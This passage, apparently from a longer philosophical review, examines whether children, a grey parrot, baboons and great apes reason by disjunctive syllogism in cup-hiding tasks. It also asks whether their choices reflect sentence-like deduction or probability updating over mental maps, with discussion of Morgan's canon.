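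| Procedure | Three cups: takes the single cup | Four cups, B empty: takes A | Four cups, reward removed from B: takes C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out what each cup must or may hold, and prefers certainty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Treats every unopened cup as a separate maybe | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Makes one guess about each reward and treats it as fact | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Stays with the pair just handled | Does not apply | 100% | 0% |

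The 50 per cent figures come from Leahy and Carey's single-guess procedure. The participant guesses one cup for each reward, treats both guesses as fact, and picks one of the two cups at random.

### Children from two and a half to five

In *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, Mody and Carey (2016) gave both tasks to 96 children, with stickers as rewards. The table shows how often the children chose the cup certain to hold a sticker.

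| Age | Three cups | Four cups |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

In the four-cup task, the youngest group chose almost equally among the three unopened cups, as children would if they treated each cup as a separate possibility. Children of this age still pass the two-cup task, so it is possible to pass that task without connecting the two cups. This makes passing it weaker evidence of deduction in any species.

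From age three, children did about as well with four cups as with three, although only the four-cup task requires an inference. Their mistakes therefore probably came from something both tasks require, such as keeping track of two rewards or seeing why a guaranteed one is better, rather than from the inference.

Mody also tried a version without hiding places. Children saw blocks A and B together set off a machine, then C and D together do the same. Next they saw that A alone did nothing, and the experimenter asked them to make the machine go. The 2½-year-olds chose equally among B, C and D, while children from three to five chose B more often than chance. The older children's ability therefore isn't limited to maps of places.

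Leahy and Carey's single-guess procedure could explain why the youngest children chose the single cup about half the time in the three-cup task. But a group might also average 50 per cent because some children understand the task and others choose at random. Leahy and colleagues (2025) report that the spread of errors doesn't fit such a mixture, and that every older two-year-old seems to choose the single cup with a probability of one half. According to Carey, about 80 per cent of three-year-olds still do this, while the rest always choose the single cup. That would give an average of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 per cent, which is what Mody and Carey found with three cups.

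### A grey parrot that did better than the children

Children start saying "or" at about three, the age at which they began to pass the four-cup task. Perhaps learning the word gives them the concept, or makes it easier to use. In *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2018), Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues tested this idea on Griffin, a 20-year-old parrot who could name objects, colours and shapes in English but knew no words for "or", "not", "and" or "if".

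With cashew halves as rewards, Griffin chose the certain cup in 33 of 40 three-cup trials, and in all 20 when the experimenters repeated the task more than two years later. In three rounds of 16 four-cup trials, he chose it 15, 13 and 15 times, or 90 per cent overall, compared with 76 per cent for five-year-old children.

He hadn't always done so well. In about 60 earlier four-cup trials he had failed, which Pepperberg and colleagues attribute to a preference for one colour and to an injured foot that made some cups hard to reach. During those trials he could have learned to choose the cup next to the empty one, because it always held a nut. They therefore mixed two kinds of control trial into later rounds:

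- **A nut on one side only.** They opened an empty cup on the side without a nut. In eight trials, Griffin never chose the cup beside it. He tried the other side six times, and twice chose the cup he had just seen was empty.
- **A nut on one side and a sweet on the other.** Griffin liked Skittles more than nuts. The experimenters opened an empty cup on the nut's side, so he could take a certain nut or gamble on one of the two cups on the other side. He gambled in five of eight trials and took the nut in the other three.

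These results rule out a fixed habit of choosing the empty cup's neighbour. But they don't test whether Griffin would have known, from finding a nut under one cup, that its neighbour was empty.

Griffin's success shows that an animal can pass the four-cup task without words for logical connectives, but not that he has *thoughts* containing them. Pepperberg and colleagues suggest that he may keep a separate mental model of each side and cross out places that turn out to be empty, which needn't involve a symbol for "not". They also mention Rescorla's proposal that such models could include probabilities. A good memory would help with any of these methods, and in earlier tests Griffin had kept track of hidden objects about as well as human adults.

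### Removing a reward

In *When can young children reason about an exclusive disjunction*, Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw (2020) suspected that children succeeded because the experimenter drew their attention to the right pair. They tested 100 children, 25 in each age group. A puppet called Sally the Snake hid one sticker in a green pair of cups and another in an orange pair. She then either revealed an empty cup or found and took a sticker. In training, the children had seen that once Sally took the only sticker from a pair, the other cup was empty.

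When Sally revealed an empty cup, even the 2½-year-olds chose its partner in 72 per cent of trials, and the 5-year-olds did so in 82 per cent. When she took a sticker, children should have switched to the other pair. The 2½-, 3- and 4-year-olds switched in 54, 60 and 74 per cent of trials. None of these rates differed reliably from the 67 per cent expected from random choice. The 5-year-olds switched in 98 per cent of trials.

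If the younger children had simply followed Sally to the pair she had just handled, they would almost never have switched. Gautam and colleagues suggest that these children understand "A or B" *inclusively*, as allowing both. On that reading, if B is empty, the sticker must be under A, but if there is a sticker under B, there may be another under A. Five-year-olds take the "or" to be *exclusive*, so when they see a sticker under B, they know that A is empty.

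This is consistent with the results, but it is a strange way to think about a sticker, which can't be under two cups at once. The children had seen just one sticker go into each pair, so they would have had to forget that or fail to use it.

The single-guess procedure predicts the results less well. A child following it should nearly always switch after Sally takes a sticker, because the child believes the only remaining sticker is in the other pair. The youngest children switched in only 54 per cent of trials, although Leahy and Carey devised this explanation partly for children of their age. Their 72 per cent success rate with an empty cup is also well above the 50 per cent that a single guess would produce.

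Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning*, replicated this high success rate but found that it didn't carry over to the three-container task with the same changes. If the changes had revealed a grasp of logic, the success should have carried over, since the three-container task is simpler. Attraction to the handled pair is a likelier explanation for the success, because nobody opens a cup in the three-container task.

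### Baboons that searched for themselves

In *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys*, Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon (2021) let the animals search the containers themselves. According to Jones and Call, four of nine olive baboons passed the preliminary tests. Each baboon then chose one of four containers, saw what was in it, and chose again from the remaining three. The baboons found food on about half of their first choices, so the same task tested both kinds of inference.

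When their first cup was empty, the baboons chose the other cup in the same pair in 59 per cent of trials (271 of 463), according to Big Think. Random choice would have given 33 per cent. Ferrigno and colleagues concluded that monkeys can reason through a whole disjunctive syllogism and that the ability doesn't require language. But the three baboons that succeeded in these trials chose at random after finding food, when they should have switched to the other pair.

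Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw's commentary, *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations* (2021), points out that this matches the pattern in children aged 2½ to four. The objection limits Ferrigno and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a disjunctive syllogism is valid whether the "or" is inclusive or exclusive. The baboons could therefore have performed one without understanding that food in one container of a pair rules out food in the other.

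The more serious difficulty is that the baboons would also have done well by searching close to the last place they looked. Jones and Call calculate that an animal that chose its first cup at random, and then always took an adjacent one, would stay within the pair in 75 per cent of trials. But it would do so just as often after finding food as after finding none, and the baboons didn't, so what they found affected their next choice, even if a habit of searching nearby also contributed.

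### The same tasks for chimpanzees

Engelmann and colleagues tested 16 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the two-cup task, the chimpanzees chose correctly in 95 per cent of trials. The 14 that had individually done better than chance went on to the three-cup task, where they chose the certain cup in only 51 per cent of trials.

Thirteen chimpanzees took part in both versions of the four-cup task. In a control condition, the four cups formed a single group, so a chimpanzee couldn't tell which cups belonged together. When the experimenter revealed an empty cup, the chimpanzees chose its partner in 48 per cent of test trials, compared with 29 per cent for the corresponding cup in the control. When she removed a piece of food, they chose the other pair in 85 per cent of test trials, compared with 75 per cent for the corresponding cups in the control. Both differences were statistically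 significant, though the second was only just significant.

The chimpanzees may have found it hard to remember which cup was open, so in a follow-up with eight chimpanzees, the experimenter left that cup open and put the cups closer together. The results barely changed, at 48 and 86 per cent.

Engelmann and colleagues compare the chimpanzees to children of three or younger when a cup is empty, but to four- and five-year-olds when food is removed. The comparison is less puzzling if we count how often each group stayed with the handled pair.

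| | Stayed after a cup turned out to be empty | Stayed after losing or finding the reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal choice | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Children aged 2½ | 72% | 46% | 26 |
| Children aged 3 | 76% | 40% | 36 |
| Children aged 4 | 80% | 26% | 54 |
| Children aged 5 | 82% | 2% | 80 |
| Baboons | 59% | About 33% | About 26 |
| Chimpanzees | 48% | 15% | 33 |

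The children's results are from Gautam and colleagues. The last column shows how much the discovery affected the next choice, and by that measure the chimpanzees were close to three-year-olds. The main difference is that the young children more often stayed with the handled pair, whatever it had contained. The procedure may partly explain this, because in Engelmann and colleagues' study the experimenter also touched all the other cups to avoid drawing attention to one pair.

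The chimpanzees clearly connected the cups within a pair, since there would have been no difference if they had treated each cup as a separate possibility. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the connection may have been loose, with the chimpanzees thinking "there is food here" about one pair and "there is food there" about the other. Seeing an empty cup would leave both thoughts in place, so the chimpanzee would pick a side at random. Seeing the food removed from one side would leave only the thought about the other side.

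This explanation predicts the same percentages as the single guess, without assuming that the animal treats its guess as fact. But Jones and Call argue that it doesn't fit their experiments with the half grape. A chimpanzee that thinks only "there is food there" should value one cup and a pair of cups equally, but the chimpanzees they tested did not.

### Is the three-cup task a fair test of deduction?

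Engelmann and colleagues write that the 51 per cent result "raises doubts" about whether chimpanzees solve the two-cup task by logical thought. Melis disagrees for three reasons.

The first is that the tasks require different things. A chimpanzee can rule out a cup in the two-cup task, but not in the three-cup task, where its premises are "there is food under A" and "there is food under B or C". To choose well there, it must compare probabilities and recognise that A is more likely to hold food than either B or C, and apes have trouble telling a certainty from an even chance.

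A chimpanzee that knows there is food under A can arguably just take it, without making any comparison. Melis grants that "A, and B or C" logically implies "A". But the chimpanzee must still see why it should set the other food aside, and that again involves the probabilities. Jones and Call make the related point that an ape offered two identical pieces of food needs self-control to keep from searching for one of them.

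Melis also questions the chance level of 50 per cent, since the chimpanzees were choosing among three cups. Engelmann and colleagues acknowledge that 51 per cent is significantly above 33 per cent. Each chance level fits a different procedure, 33 per cent for choosing at random among the cups and 50 per cent for choosing at random between the two sides. The chimpanzees' 51 per cent rules out the first procedure but is consistent with the second.

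Individual chimpanzees' results don't settle this. Melis notes that a few chose the certain cup about 75 per cent of the time, or in nine of 12 trials. But if 14 chimpanzees picked a side at random, we should expect about one to do at least that well.

His third reason is that deduction doesn't require certainty, so mistakes don't rule it out. Failing a hard task also doesn't show that someone solved an easier one by other means. Most people would do badly in a university logic exam, but nobody concludes that they never make simple deductions. Melis suggests that three cups may confuse apes as much as the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about three doors, confuses people.

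The 51 per cent isn't evidence that chimpanzees can't deduce, and the four-cup task calls for the same caution. Suppose a chimpanzee deduces that there is food under A. It also knows that there is food under C or D, so if it sees no advantage in certainty, it will pick a side at random and choose A half the time. When the experimenter removes food from B, the chimpanzee will deduce that A is empty and always choose the other side. A single guess would produce the same percentages, which are close to what Engelmann and colleagues found. The chimpanzees may therefore have made the deduction and failed to take advantage of it.

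### Great apes and a reversed rule

Jones and Call gave the four-cup task to 24 great apes at Twycross Zoo in England, most of which had little experience of such experiments. Nineteen completed enough trials to be included: eight bonobos, six chimpanzees, three gorillas and two orangutans. In one version the experimenter opened the first cup, as with the children, and in the other the ape opened it, as with the baboons.

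When the experimenter opened the cup, the apes stayed with the same pair in 40 per cent of trials if the cup was empty and in 31 per cent if it had held food. This nine-point difference is much smaller than the one in Uganda. Engelmann and colleagues had admitted only chimpanzees that passed the two-cup task, whereas Jones and Call screened only for memory and understanding of the procedure. Across both versions, the contents of the first cup had a reliable effect on the apes as a group, but the chimpanzees showed no clear sign of it.

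Two apes did very well when they searched the first cup themselves. A five-year-old female orangutan switched pairs in 8 per cent of trials after finding nothing, but in 89 per cent after finding food. For a nine-year-old male gorilla, the figures were 14 and 67 per cent. Neither did nearly as well when the experimenter opened the first cup.

An ape could get these results by following a simple rule of switching pairs after finding food and staying after finding nothing. Jones and Call therefore ran a second experiment with control trials in which they put both pieces of food in the same pair. In those trials, an ape should stay after finding food and switch after finding nothing. They tested the nine apes that had shown some success and six experienced chimpanzees from Edinburgh Zoo.

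The apes no longer succeeded in the ordinary trials. The Twycross apes switched equally often whether or not the first cup had held food. The Edinburgh chimpanzees should always have switched after finding food, but they did so in only about a quarter of those trials, compared with about half of the trials after an empty cup. In the control trials, both groups did adjust their choices in the right direction.

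Jones and Call conclude that if the apes had used logic in the first experiment, they couldn't apply it flexibly. But there were twice as many control trials as ordinary ones, so the apes may have carried over the choices that were usually rewarded. The Edinburgh chimpanzees' choices in the ordinary trials tended to fit this explanation. Both groups had also passed the two-cup task with the half grape. Jones and Call therefore suspect that the four-cup task requires too much memory and attention to be a good test of apes' reasoning.

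### Do words help?

Children have words that could help them with these tasks. In *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, Grigoroglou, Chan and Ganea used a negative sentence to tell children which cup was empty, instead of showing them. The 2½-year-olds chose the right cup in 54.2 per cent of trials and the three-year-olds in 58.1 per cent. Mody and Carey's figures were 36 and 58 per cent, so the sentence seems to have helped only the younger group.

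Grigoroglou and colleagues conclude that older two-year-olds understand negation well enough to use it in abstract reasoning. They may be right, but 54 per cent is close to what a single guess would produce. Gautam and colleagues' 2½-year-olds also did better, at 72 per cent, after seeing an empty cup. A spoken "not" may be one of several changes that make the task easier for young children.

Two other studies found evidence of more logic in young children than the cup tasks suggest. In *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, 73 three-year-olds reliably chose a gumball machine that must produce the gumball they wanted over one that only might. In *A Continuity in Logical Development*, Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024) studied 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years as they learned new words, learned facts about a person and identified the winner of a race. In all three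 situations, the toddlers considered and rejected the alternatives before settling on an answer, and maps of places alone would not explain that range.

Both studies conclude that children have the ability before they have much command of logical words. Carey, in her commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, counts only infants younger than 17 or 18 months as lacking the relevant language, because children learning French or Hungarian understand words for "no" and "not" by that age. At 15 months, infants fail even the two-cup task, and half the time they choose the cup they have just seen is empty. Control experiments showed that they remembered the toy and wanted it. At 17 months, they pass without training.

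Quilty-Dunn and colleagues had cited an experiment with 12-month-olds as evidence that logic appears earlier. The infants watch as a screen hides a ball and a snake, and a cup then scoops up one of them without revealing which. The snake comes out from behind the screen and goes back, so the ball must be in the cup. Infants look longer if the ball then appears from behind the screen, as though they had worked out that it was in the cup.

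Carey offers an explanation that doesn't require infants to represent "or" or "not". She proposes that they keep one mental record for each hidden object and match records to objects one by one. When the snake appears, they match its record to the object behind the screen, which leaves the ball's record for the object in the cup. Her argument has the same form as Rescorla's about the dog.

Carey makes a similar case about animals. Apart from adult great apes, often half or more of the animals in a study fail the two-cup task, even after hundreds of training trials, and she thinks those that pass the harder tasks may not be using logical connectives. But the timing of children's success can't show that exclusion in general requires words, because apes, baboons and parrots can do it without words. Carey accepts that logical connectives could exist without words, but says these experiments haven't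 found any.

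## Could any behaviour tell a map from a sentence?

Psychologists gave children and animals the cup tasks to find out whether they deduce. But a creature could make the same choices without deducing, just by shifting probability among maps of the cups.

### How a map user would choose

In the four-cup task, the experimenter hides one reward under A or B and another under C or D. There are four possible arrangements (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), so an ideal map user needs four maps and should give each a probability of 0.25. If the experimenter opens B and it is empty, Bayes's rule eliminates the two maps with a reward under B and raises the other two to 0.5 each. Both of these have a reward under A, but one has the second reward under C and the other has it under D. If the experimenter instead removes a reward from under B, the two remaining maps have nothing under A.

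Adding up the maps gives the probability that each cup still holds a reward:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experimenter opens a cup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After B turns out to be empty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the experimenter removes a reward from B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three-cup task needs only two maps. Both have a reward under the single cup, so the probability of a reward there is 1, while it is 0.5 for each cup in the pair.

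The map user should choose A when B is empty, C or D when B held a reward, and the single cup when there are three cups. A perfect deductive reasoner that prefers certainty would do the same. High scores like those of Griffin the parrot are therefore no evidence for sentences over maps. Low scores, like the chimpanzees' 51 per cent with three cups, don't favour either explanation, since neither ideal reasoner would do so badly. If an animal's mind works in one of these ways, something else, such as forgetting, must cause its errors.

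Mody and Carey (2016) say in a footnote that their proposal applies equally if children reason with mental models instead of sentence-like thoughts. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda use the broader term "disjunctive inference", which covers both a mental "or" and a complete list of mutually exclusive models, and say that nobody yet knows which one children use.

### Does confidence rise as options run out?

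Both explanations predict that ruling out one option will make an animal more confident about the others. *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) describes two experiments from 2001 that tested this.

Watson and colleagues hid an object behind one of three screens and let dogs and young children search in any order. After finding nothing behind the first two, five-year-olds sped up towards the third, while dogs slowed down, as though each failure had weakened their association between the screens and the object.

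This closely resembles the crossroads scene, and neither explanation easily accounts for the result. An updating dog that considers the three screens equally likely should become more confident even if it suspects that the object is behind none of them, as in the earlier off-road map example. But a dog's speed also depends on its eagerness, which two failures may have reduced.

Call and Carpenter hid an object in one of three containers for chimpanzees and 2½-year-old children. After finding two containers empty, a confident searcher could have reached into the last one without looking. The chimpanzees and children did so on only about 20 per cent of trials, no more often than after finding just one empty. In Jones and Call's half-grape experiments, however, chimpanzees kept their cup more often once they knew that the other was empty. Looking takes a chimpanzee almost no effort, while giving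 up half a grape is a real loss, so the half-grape test may be the better measure of confidence.

### Unreliable evidence and uneven chances

Deduction and updating can lead to different choices when a look under a cup doesn't settle what is there. Suppose an ape looks under B so briefly that it would miss food there one time in five. If it sees nothing and updates, it should put the probability that the food is under A at 0.83. It should still prefer A to C or D, but swap A for a guaranteed piece of food worth nine tenths as much. An ape that had deduced that the food was under A should refuse the swap.

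An average over many trials could hide this difference. A deducing ape might accept "not B" after some brief looks and not after others, so its average choices would seem to reflect partial confidence. Experimenters would have to measure confidence on each trial, perhaps by finding the smallest guaranteed piece of the reward that the ape would accept instead of gambling on the whole. An updating ape should always require about 0.83 of the reward, while a deducing ape should require nearly all of it on some trials and about half on others.

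Uneven starting chances make no difference after a clear look, because a certain reward is still better than a probable one. They can reverse the choice after a poor look. Suppose there are only two cups, and the food has been under B in nine trials out of ten. If the ape looks briefly under B and sees nothing, the probability that the food is there falls only from 0.9 to 0.64. An ape that updates probabilities should still choose B, even though it looked empty, while an ape that had concluded "not B" should choose A.

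*Irresistibly logical* (Braswell, Firestone and Cesana-Arlotti, 2025) tested human adults in a task where exclusion and past frequencies favoured different objects. People had to identify objects as they came into view. The object that exclusion predicted appeared only half as often as the alternative, yet people often mistook the alternative for it. They seem to be making an inference that ignores frequencies, but a Bayesian who was very sure that hidden objects keep their identity would also need many surprises to change their mind.

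These tests could distinguish deducing from updating, but not sentences from maps, since an ape could attach its probabilities to either.

### Memory and mistakes

Format might matter more when an animal has a lot to remember. An animal that thinks in sentences could store one "or" sentence for each pair of cups, whereas one that thinks in maps of the whole table would need twice as many maps with each added pair.

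| Pairs of cups | "Or" sentences | Maps of the whole table | Separate maps of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 10 |

If an animal's performance collapsed as the number of pairs rose from two to five, it might be using maps of the whole table. But a map user can avoid the doubling, as the last column shows. The hiding place in one pair is independent of those in the others, so a map user can treat each pair separately without losing information.

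The kind of mistake an animal makes might reveal more than the number of mistakes. If a map user has forgotten the map with rewards under A and D, and B turns out to be empty, only the map with rewards under A and C is left, so the animal is certain of both cups. It will choose C half the time, and it won't swap C for half a grape. A sentence user that has forgotten "C or D" will have no reason to choose C. If it has forgotten "A or B" instead, it will choose C or D but be unsure of its choice. Confident mistakes would therefore be some evidence for maps, but only weak evidence, because a sentence user might also forget half of "C or D" and remember only "C".

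The existing data on mistakes don't distinguish the formats. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum suggest in their reply to critics, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, that young children fail the cup tasks because of the memory load. Three-year-olds chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time with transparent gumball machines, which leave less to remember. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also consider whether children score 50 per cent with three cups because they like to pick each side equally often. Against this, three-year-olds who had to throw away one container took it from the pair in 81 per cent of trials. But the children may have liked the symmetry of one container on each side, which Quilty-Dunn and colleagues propose checking with sweets in plain view. A heavy memory load would also hinder a map user, so even if it explains the failures,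 the children could be using either format.

### Can infants exclude things that aren't places?

A spatial map shows where things are, so exclusion that did not involve places would be harder to explain with maps. Some experiments with infants come close to showing such exclusion.

*Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which infants saw a cup scoop up one of two objects hidden behind a screen. The objects, such as an umbrella and a doll, had identical tops, so infants couldn't tell which one was in the cup. In one version, the screen then dropped to reveal the umbrella. After the umbrella left, infants saw that the cup held either the doll or, impossibly, the umbrella.

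In the other version, the umbrella came out from behind the screen and went back. Then either the umbrella came out again or, impossibly, the doll did. The table gives the average time infants looked at each ending, with 24 infants in each row.

| Version | Age | Possible ending | Impossible ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup revealed its contents | 12 months | 6.2 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| The cup revealed its contents | 19 months | 7.7 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
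| An object came out from behind the screen | 12 months | 4.2 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| An object came out from behind the screen | 19 months | 4.9 seconds | 6.2 seconds |

The infants weren't just reacting to seeing the same object twice, because this happened in the impossible ending of one version and the possible ending of the other. Before the ending, they also seem to have worked out what was in the cup. When the umbrella appeared, their pupils widened more than those of infants who had seen which object the cup picked up. They looked from the umbrella to the cup in 71 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent for the other infants.

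These scenes are still easy to map. One map has the doll in the cup and the umbrella behind the screen, the other swaps them, and seeing the umbrella eliminates one map. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues accept that a Bayesian model could imitate deduction here by trying the most likely alternative first. They prefer the logical explanation because they think it assumes less, and because the model would have to represent the alternatives, which they consider equivalent to an "or". But a set of alternatives, like the dog's three maps, can support the same inference as an "or" without having any part that means "or".

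The infants may not have considered alternatives at all. Carey proposed that they match records of objects to objects one by one. In *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019) similarly suggest that infants keep a running record of the scene. When the cup comes out, they delete the objects' locations, because either object could be in the cup. When the umbrella appears, they fill in its location, which leaves only the cup for the doll. Jasbi and colleagues also point out that the difference in looks towards the cup wasn't statistically significant for the 12-month-olds alone. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that adults' pupils widen in the same way. If object tracking is the explanation, adults must also use it here, even though they can deduce the answer.

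Infants might also make a single guess about the cup and revise it if it proves wrong. *Thinking about possibilities*, the introduction to a collection of articles, reports evidence against this. Pupil measurements suggested that 14-month-olds represented two incompatible possibilities at once. But *Thinking about possibilities* suggests that infants may represent the possibilities only implicitly, without being able to reason about how they are related.

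Feiman and colleagues tested exclusion in infants with two kinds of content. The first task was the two-cup task, with buckets and a toy. In the second, two blocks together made a machine light up, and then one of them failed to do so alone. The table shows how often infants chose the other bucket or block, where chance is 50 per cent.

| Age | Buckets | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 49.5% | 53% |
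| 17 months | 69% | 60% |
| 19 months | Not tested | 65% |

In the control task with buckets, where infants could see which bucket the toy went into, the 15-month-olds found it in 72 per cent of trials. Infants started to succeed with buckets and blocks at similar ages, which might mean that one ability underlies both. The match is only rough, because the 15- and 17-month-olds didn't differ reliably with the blocks.

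A map of places doesn't show which block can start a machine, but a Bayesian reasoner could instead use hypotheses about causes: only the first block works, only the second works, either works alone, or the machine needs both. If the two blocks together start the machine but the first fails alone, then either only the second works or the machine needs both. An ideal reasoner of either kind should therefore use both blocks, which is certain to work. Feiman and colleagues excluded trials in which infants did this, because the infants might just have been copying the experimenter.

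Other experiments involve people's preferences. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020) showed 14-month-olds a hand that repeatedly chose one toy over another, for example a car over a ball. Later, only the toys' identical tops were visible until the ball briefly came into view. Infants then looked for an average of 10 seconds when the hand reached for the ball, but 6.9 seconds when it reached for the other toy, which had to be the car. The pattern reversed in infants who had seen the hand take a toy with no alternative present, so the ball's movement alone doesn't explain the first result.

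In a final experiment, infants learned a new preference by working out which hidden toy the hand had chosen. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda acknowledge that the infants might first work out which toy is hidden and only then think about what the person likes. In that case, the exclusion would still be about objects and their locations.

Wang and Cesana-Arlotti (2025), in *Core Logic*, present a case that is harder to explain with maps. In their study of 14-month-olds, a chance physical event could turn out in more than one way, and some outcomes would have made a person's behaviour irrational. The infants seemed to exclude those outcomes, infer what the person preferred, and show surprise when the person later acted against that preference. A further experiment ruled out a simple reaction to novelty. Wang and Cesana-Arlotti conclude that infants have a general-purpose logic that is not limited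 to objects or people.

A map of places alone can't represent that a choice would be irrational. But a Bayesian model could assign probabilities to combinations of a physical outcome and a preference. The infants would then need a way to represent preferences, but not a symbol for "or". So these results count against the idea that infants think only in spatial maps, but much less against the idea that they update probabilities over other kinds of alternatives.

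### The same content in different formats

A sceptic could argue that no behavioural test will identify the format of an animal's thought. Arango Muñoz concludes from Camp's work on baboons that it is hard to work out a thought's form from its content, because different formats can carry the same content. For any finite set of arrangements in the cup tasks, one could build a creature with a map of each arrangement and another with a sentence describing each. If both started with the same probabilities and followed the same rules for updating and choosing, they would make the same choice every time.

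This argument is convincing about choices, but it doesn't cover how long the creatures take or what they do when they forget something. A test could use Camp's point that a map updates all its directions at once. An animal that knew where several foods were could watch an experimenter move one of them. If it then got some of the new directions wrong, it would probably be storing them separately. The sceptic can reply that a list of coordinates would pass the test too, or that a sentence user might update all its sentences quickly. But such a reply makes a new claim about how the animal's mind works, which further experiments can test.

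Someone who shares Kent Johnson's doubts about "map" and "language" as categories could ask a narrower question, such as whether the same mental "or" or "not" operates across different subjects. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda based their conclusion about toddlers on eye movements. Toddlers who were already looking at the right answer glanced at the alternative and back before pointing in 57 per cent of trials that required exclusion, but in only 23 per cent of the others. Their eye movements were similar in all three tasks, which suggests that they used the same procedure in each. But that procedure might be to check each item on a list and drop the ones that don't fit, which doesn't need a symbol for "or".

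Feiman and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which is whether practice at one kind of exclusion improves another. *Logical thought and logical words* (2026) reports such an experiment with three-year-olds. One group of 24 practised working out which of two objects was in a cup, without hearing the word "or". Another 24 played a similar game in which they could see what the cup picked up. Both groups then heard sentences such as "The object is the car or the ball" and had to identify which of three objects it was. Children who had practised exclusion named one of the two objects in the sentence in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 75 per cent for the other group. Random choice would give 67 per cent.

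Practice without words therefore helped children understand the word "or", as we would expect if the word and the wordless inference use the same mental symbol. Alternatively, the practice may just have got them used to keeping two candidates in mind. Apes couldn't take the part of the test that uses sentences, but an experimenter could let them practise exclusion with sounds and then test them with hiding places. If this practice helped more than an equally long game without exclusion, the apes would probably be using something more general than a map of the hiding places.

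## Does Morgan's canon favour the map explanation?

When two explanations predict the same behaviour, researchers can look for a test that separates them or a general reason to prefer one. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, often cite Morgan's canon as such a reason. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that researchers must never attribute an action to "a higher psychical faculty" if they can attribute it to one "which stands lower in the psychological scale".

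In the 1903 edition, Morgan offered "processes" as a substitute for "faculty". He also added that researchers may explain an action by a higher process if they already have independent evidence that the animal has that process. So if dogs had shown elsewhere that they deduce, the canon would not count against deduction at the crossroads.

### What Morgan meant by "higher" and "lower"

According to Heyes's *Simple Minds* (2011), Morgan ranked instinct lowest, intelligence above it and reason highest. Intelligence in his sense works by associative learning, which links events with each other, or an action with its result.

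Morgan watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony pushed his head through the railings in one place after another to look at the road, until he happened to lift the latch and noticed the gate swinging open. He then needed about a dozen outings over nearly three weeks before he went straight to the right place. Morgan concluded that Tony had learned what worked without any idea of why, though a visitor who saw only the finished habit might have thought that he understood latches. For his behaviour to count as reasoning, Tony would have had to form a general conception of how the means led to the end.

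Another of Morgan's cases is closer to that of Chrysippus's dog at the crossroads. A dog chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery nearly every morning and always lost it in a drain at the end. One day the dog took a short cut to the drain and caught the rabbit there. The writer who reported this thought the dog had concluded that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan answered that the sight of the rabbit might just have reminded the dog of the drain. L. T. Hobhouse, who also experimented on animals, objected that the dog wanted the rabbit, so it needed the idea of the *rabbit at the drain*, not just of the drain. Morgan replied that he had meant that expectation, and that it was still intelligence because it came from experience without analysis.

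A dog that expects its quarry in a certain place isn't necessarily reasoning in Morgan's sense. Morgan might also rank a map below a deduction, since a map shows how things are related without a separate symbol for the relation, whereas a mental "or" is separate from the thoughts it joins. But weighing three maps against one another goes beyond anything he described as intelligence, so Rescorla's model has no clear place on his scale.

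The scale may also rest on an assumption about language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the historian Gregory Radick's view that Morgan first based the canon on Max Müller's claim that reason requires language, and only later defended it by appeal to evolution. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, find this account incomplete and stress Morgan's turn to experiments. If Radick is right, anyone who ranks deduction as "higher" on Morgan's authority has partly assumed an answer to whether animals can reason without language.

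### The argument against deduction

William Seager, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that Rescorla's main motivation is something like Morgan's canon. He also reads Camp's reply to Cheney and Seyfarth as relying on the canon, together with her claim that baboons could manage without a language of thought. Applied to the dog, the argument would be:

1. Updating probabilities over maps can explain the dog's behaviour.
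2. Updating over maps is a lower process than deduction.
3. There is no independent evidence that dogs deduce.
4. Without such evidence, we should not attribute behaviour to a higher process if a lower one can explain it.
5. Therefore, we should not attribute the dog's behaviour to deduction.

The model satisfies premise 1, but only for a scene in a story. Morgan distrusted such stories. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich describe his criticism of a report about an orangutan that untied three knots in a rope. The witness wrote that the animal recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires", which was an inference, not an observation. The story of Chrysippus's dog also leaves out how often the dog had hunted at crossroads before.

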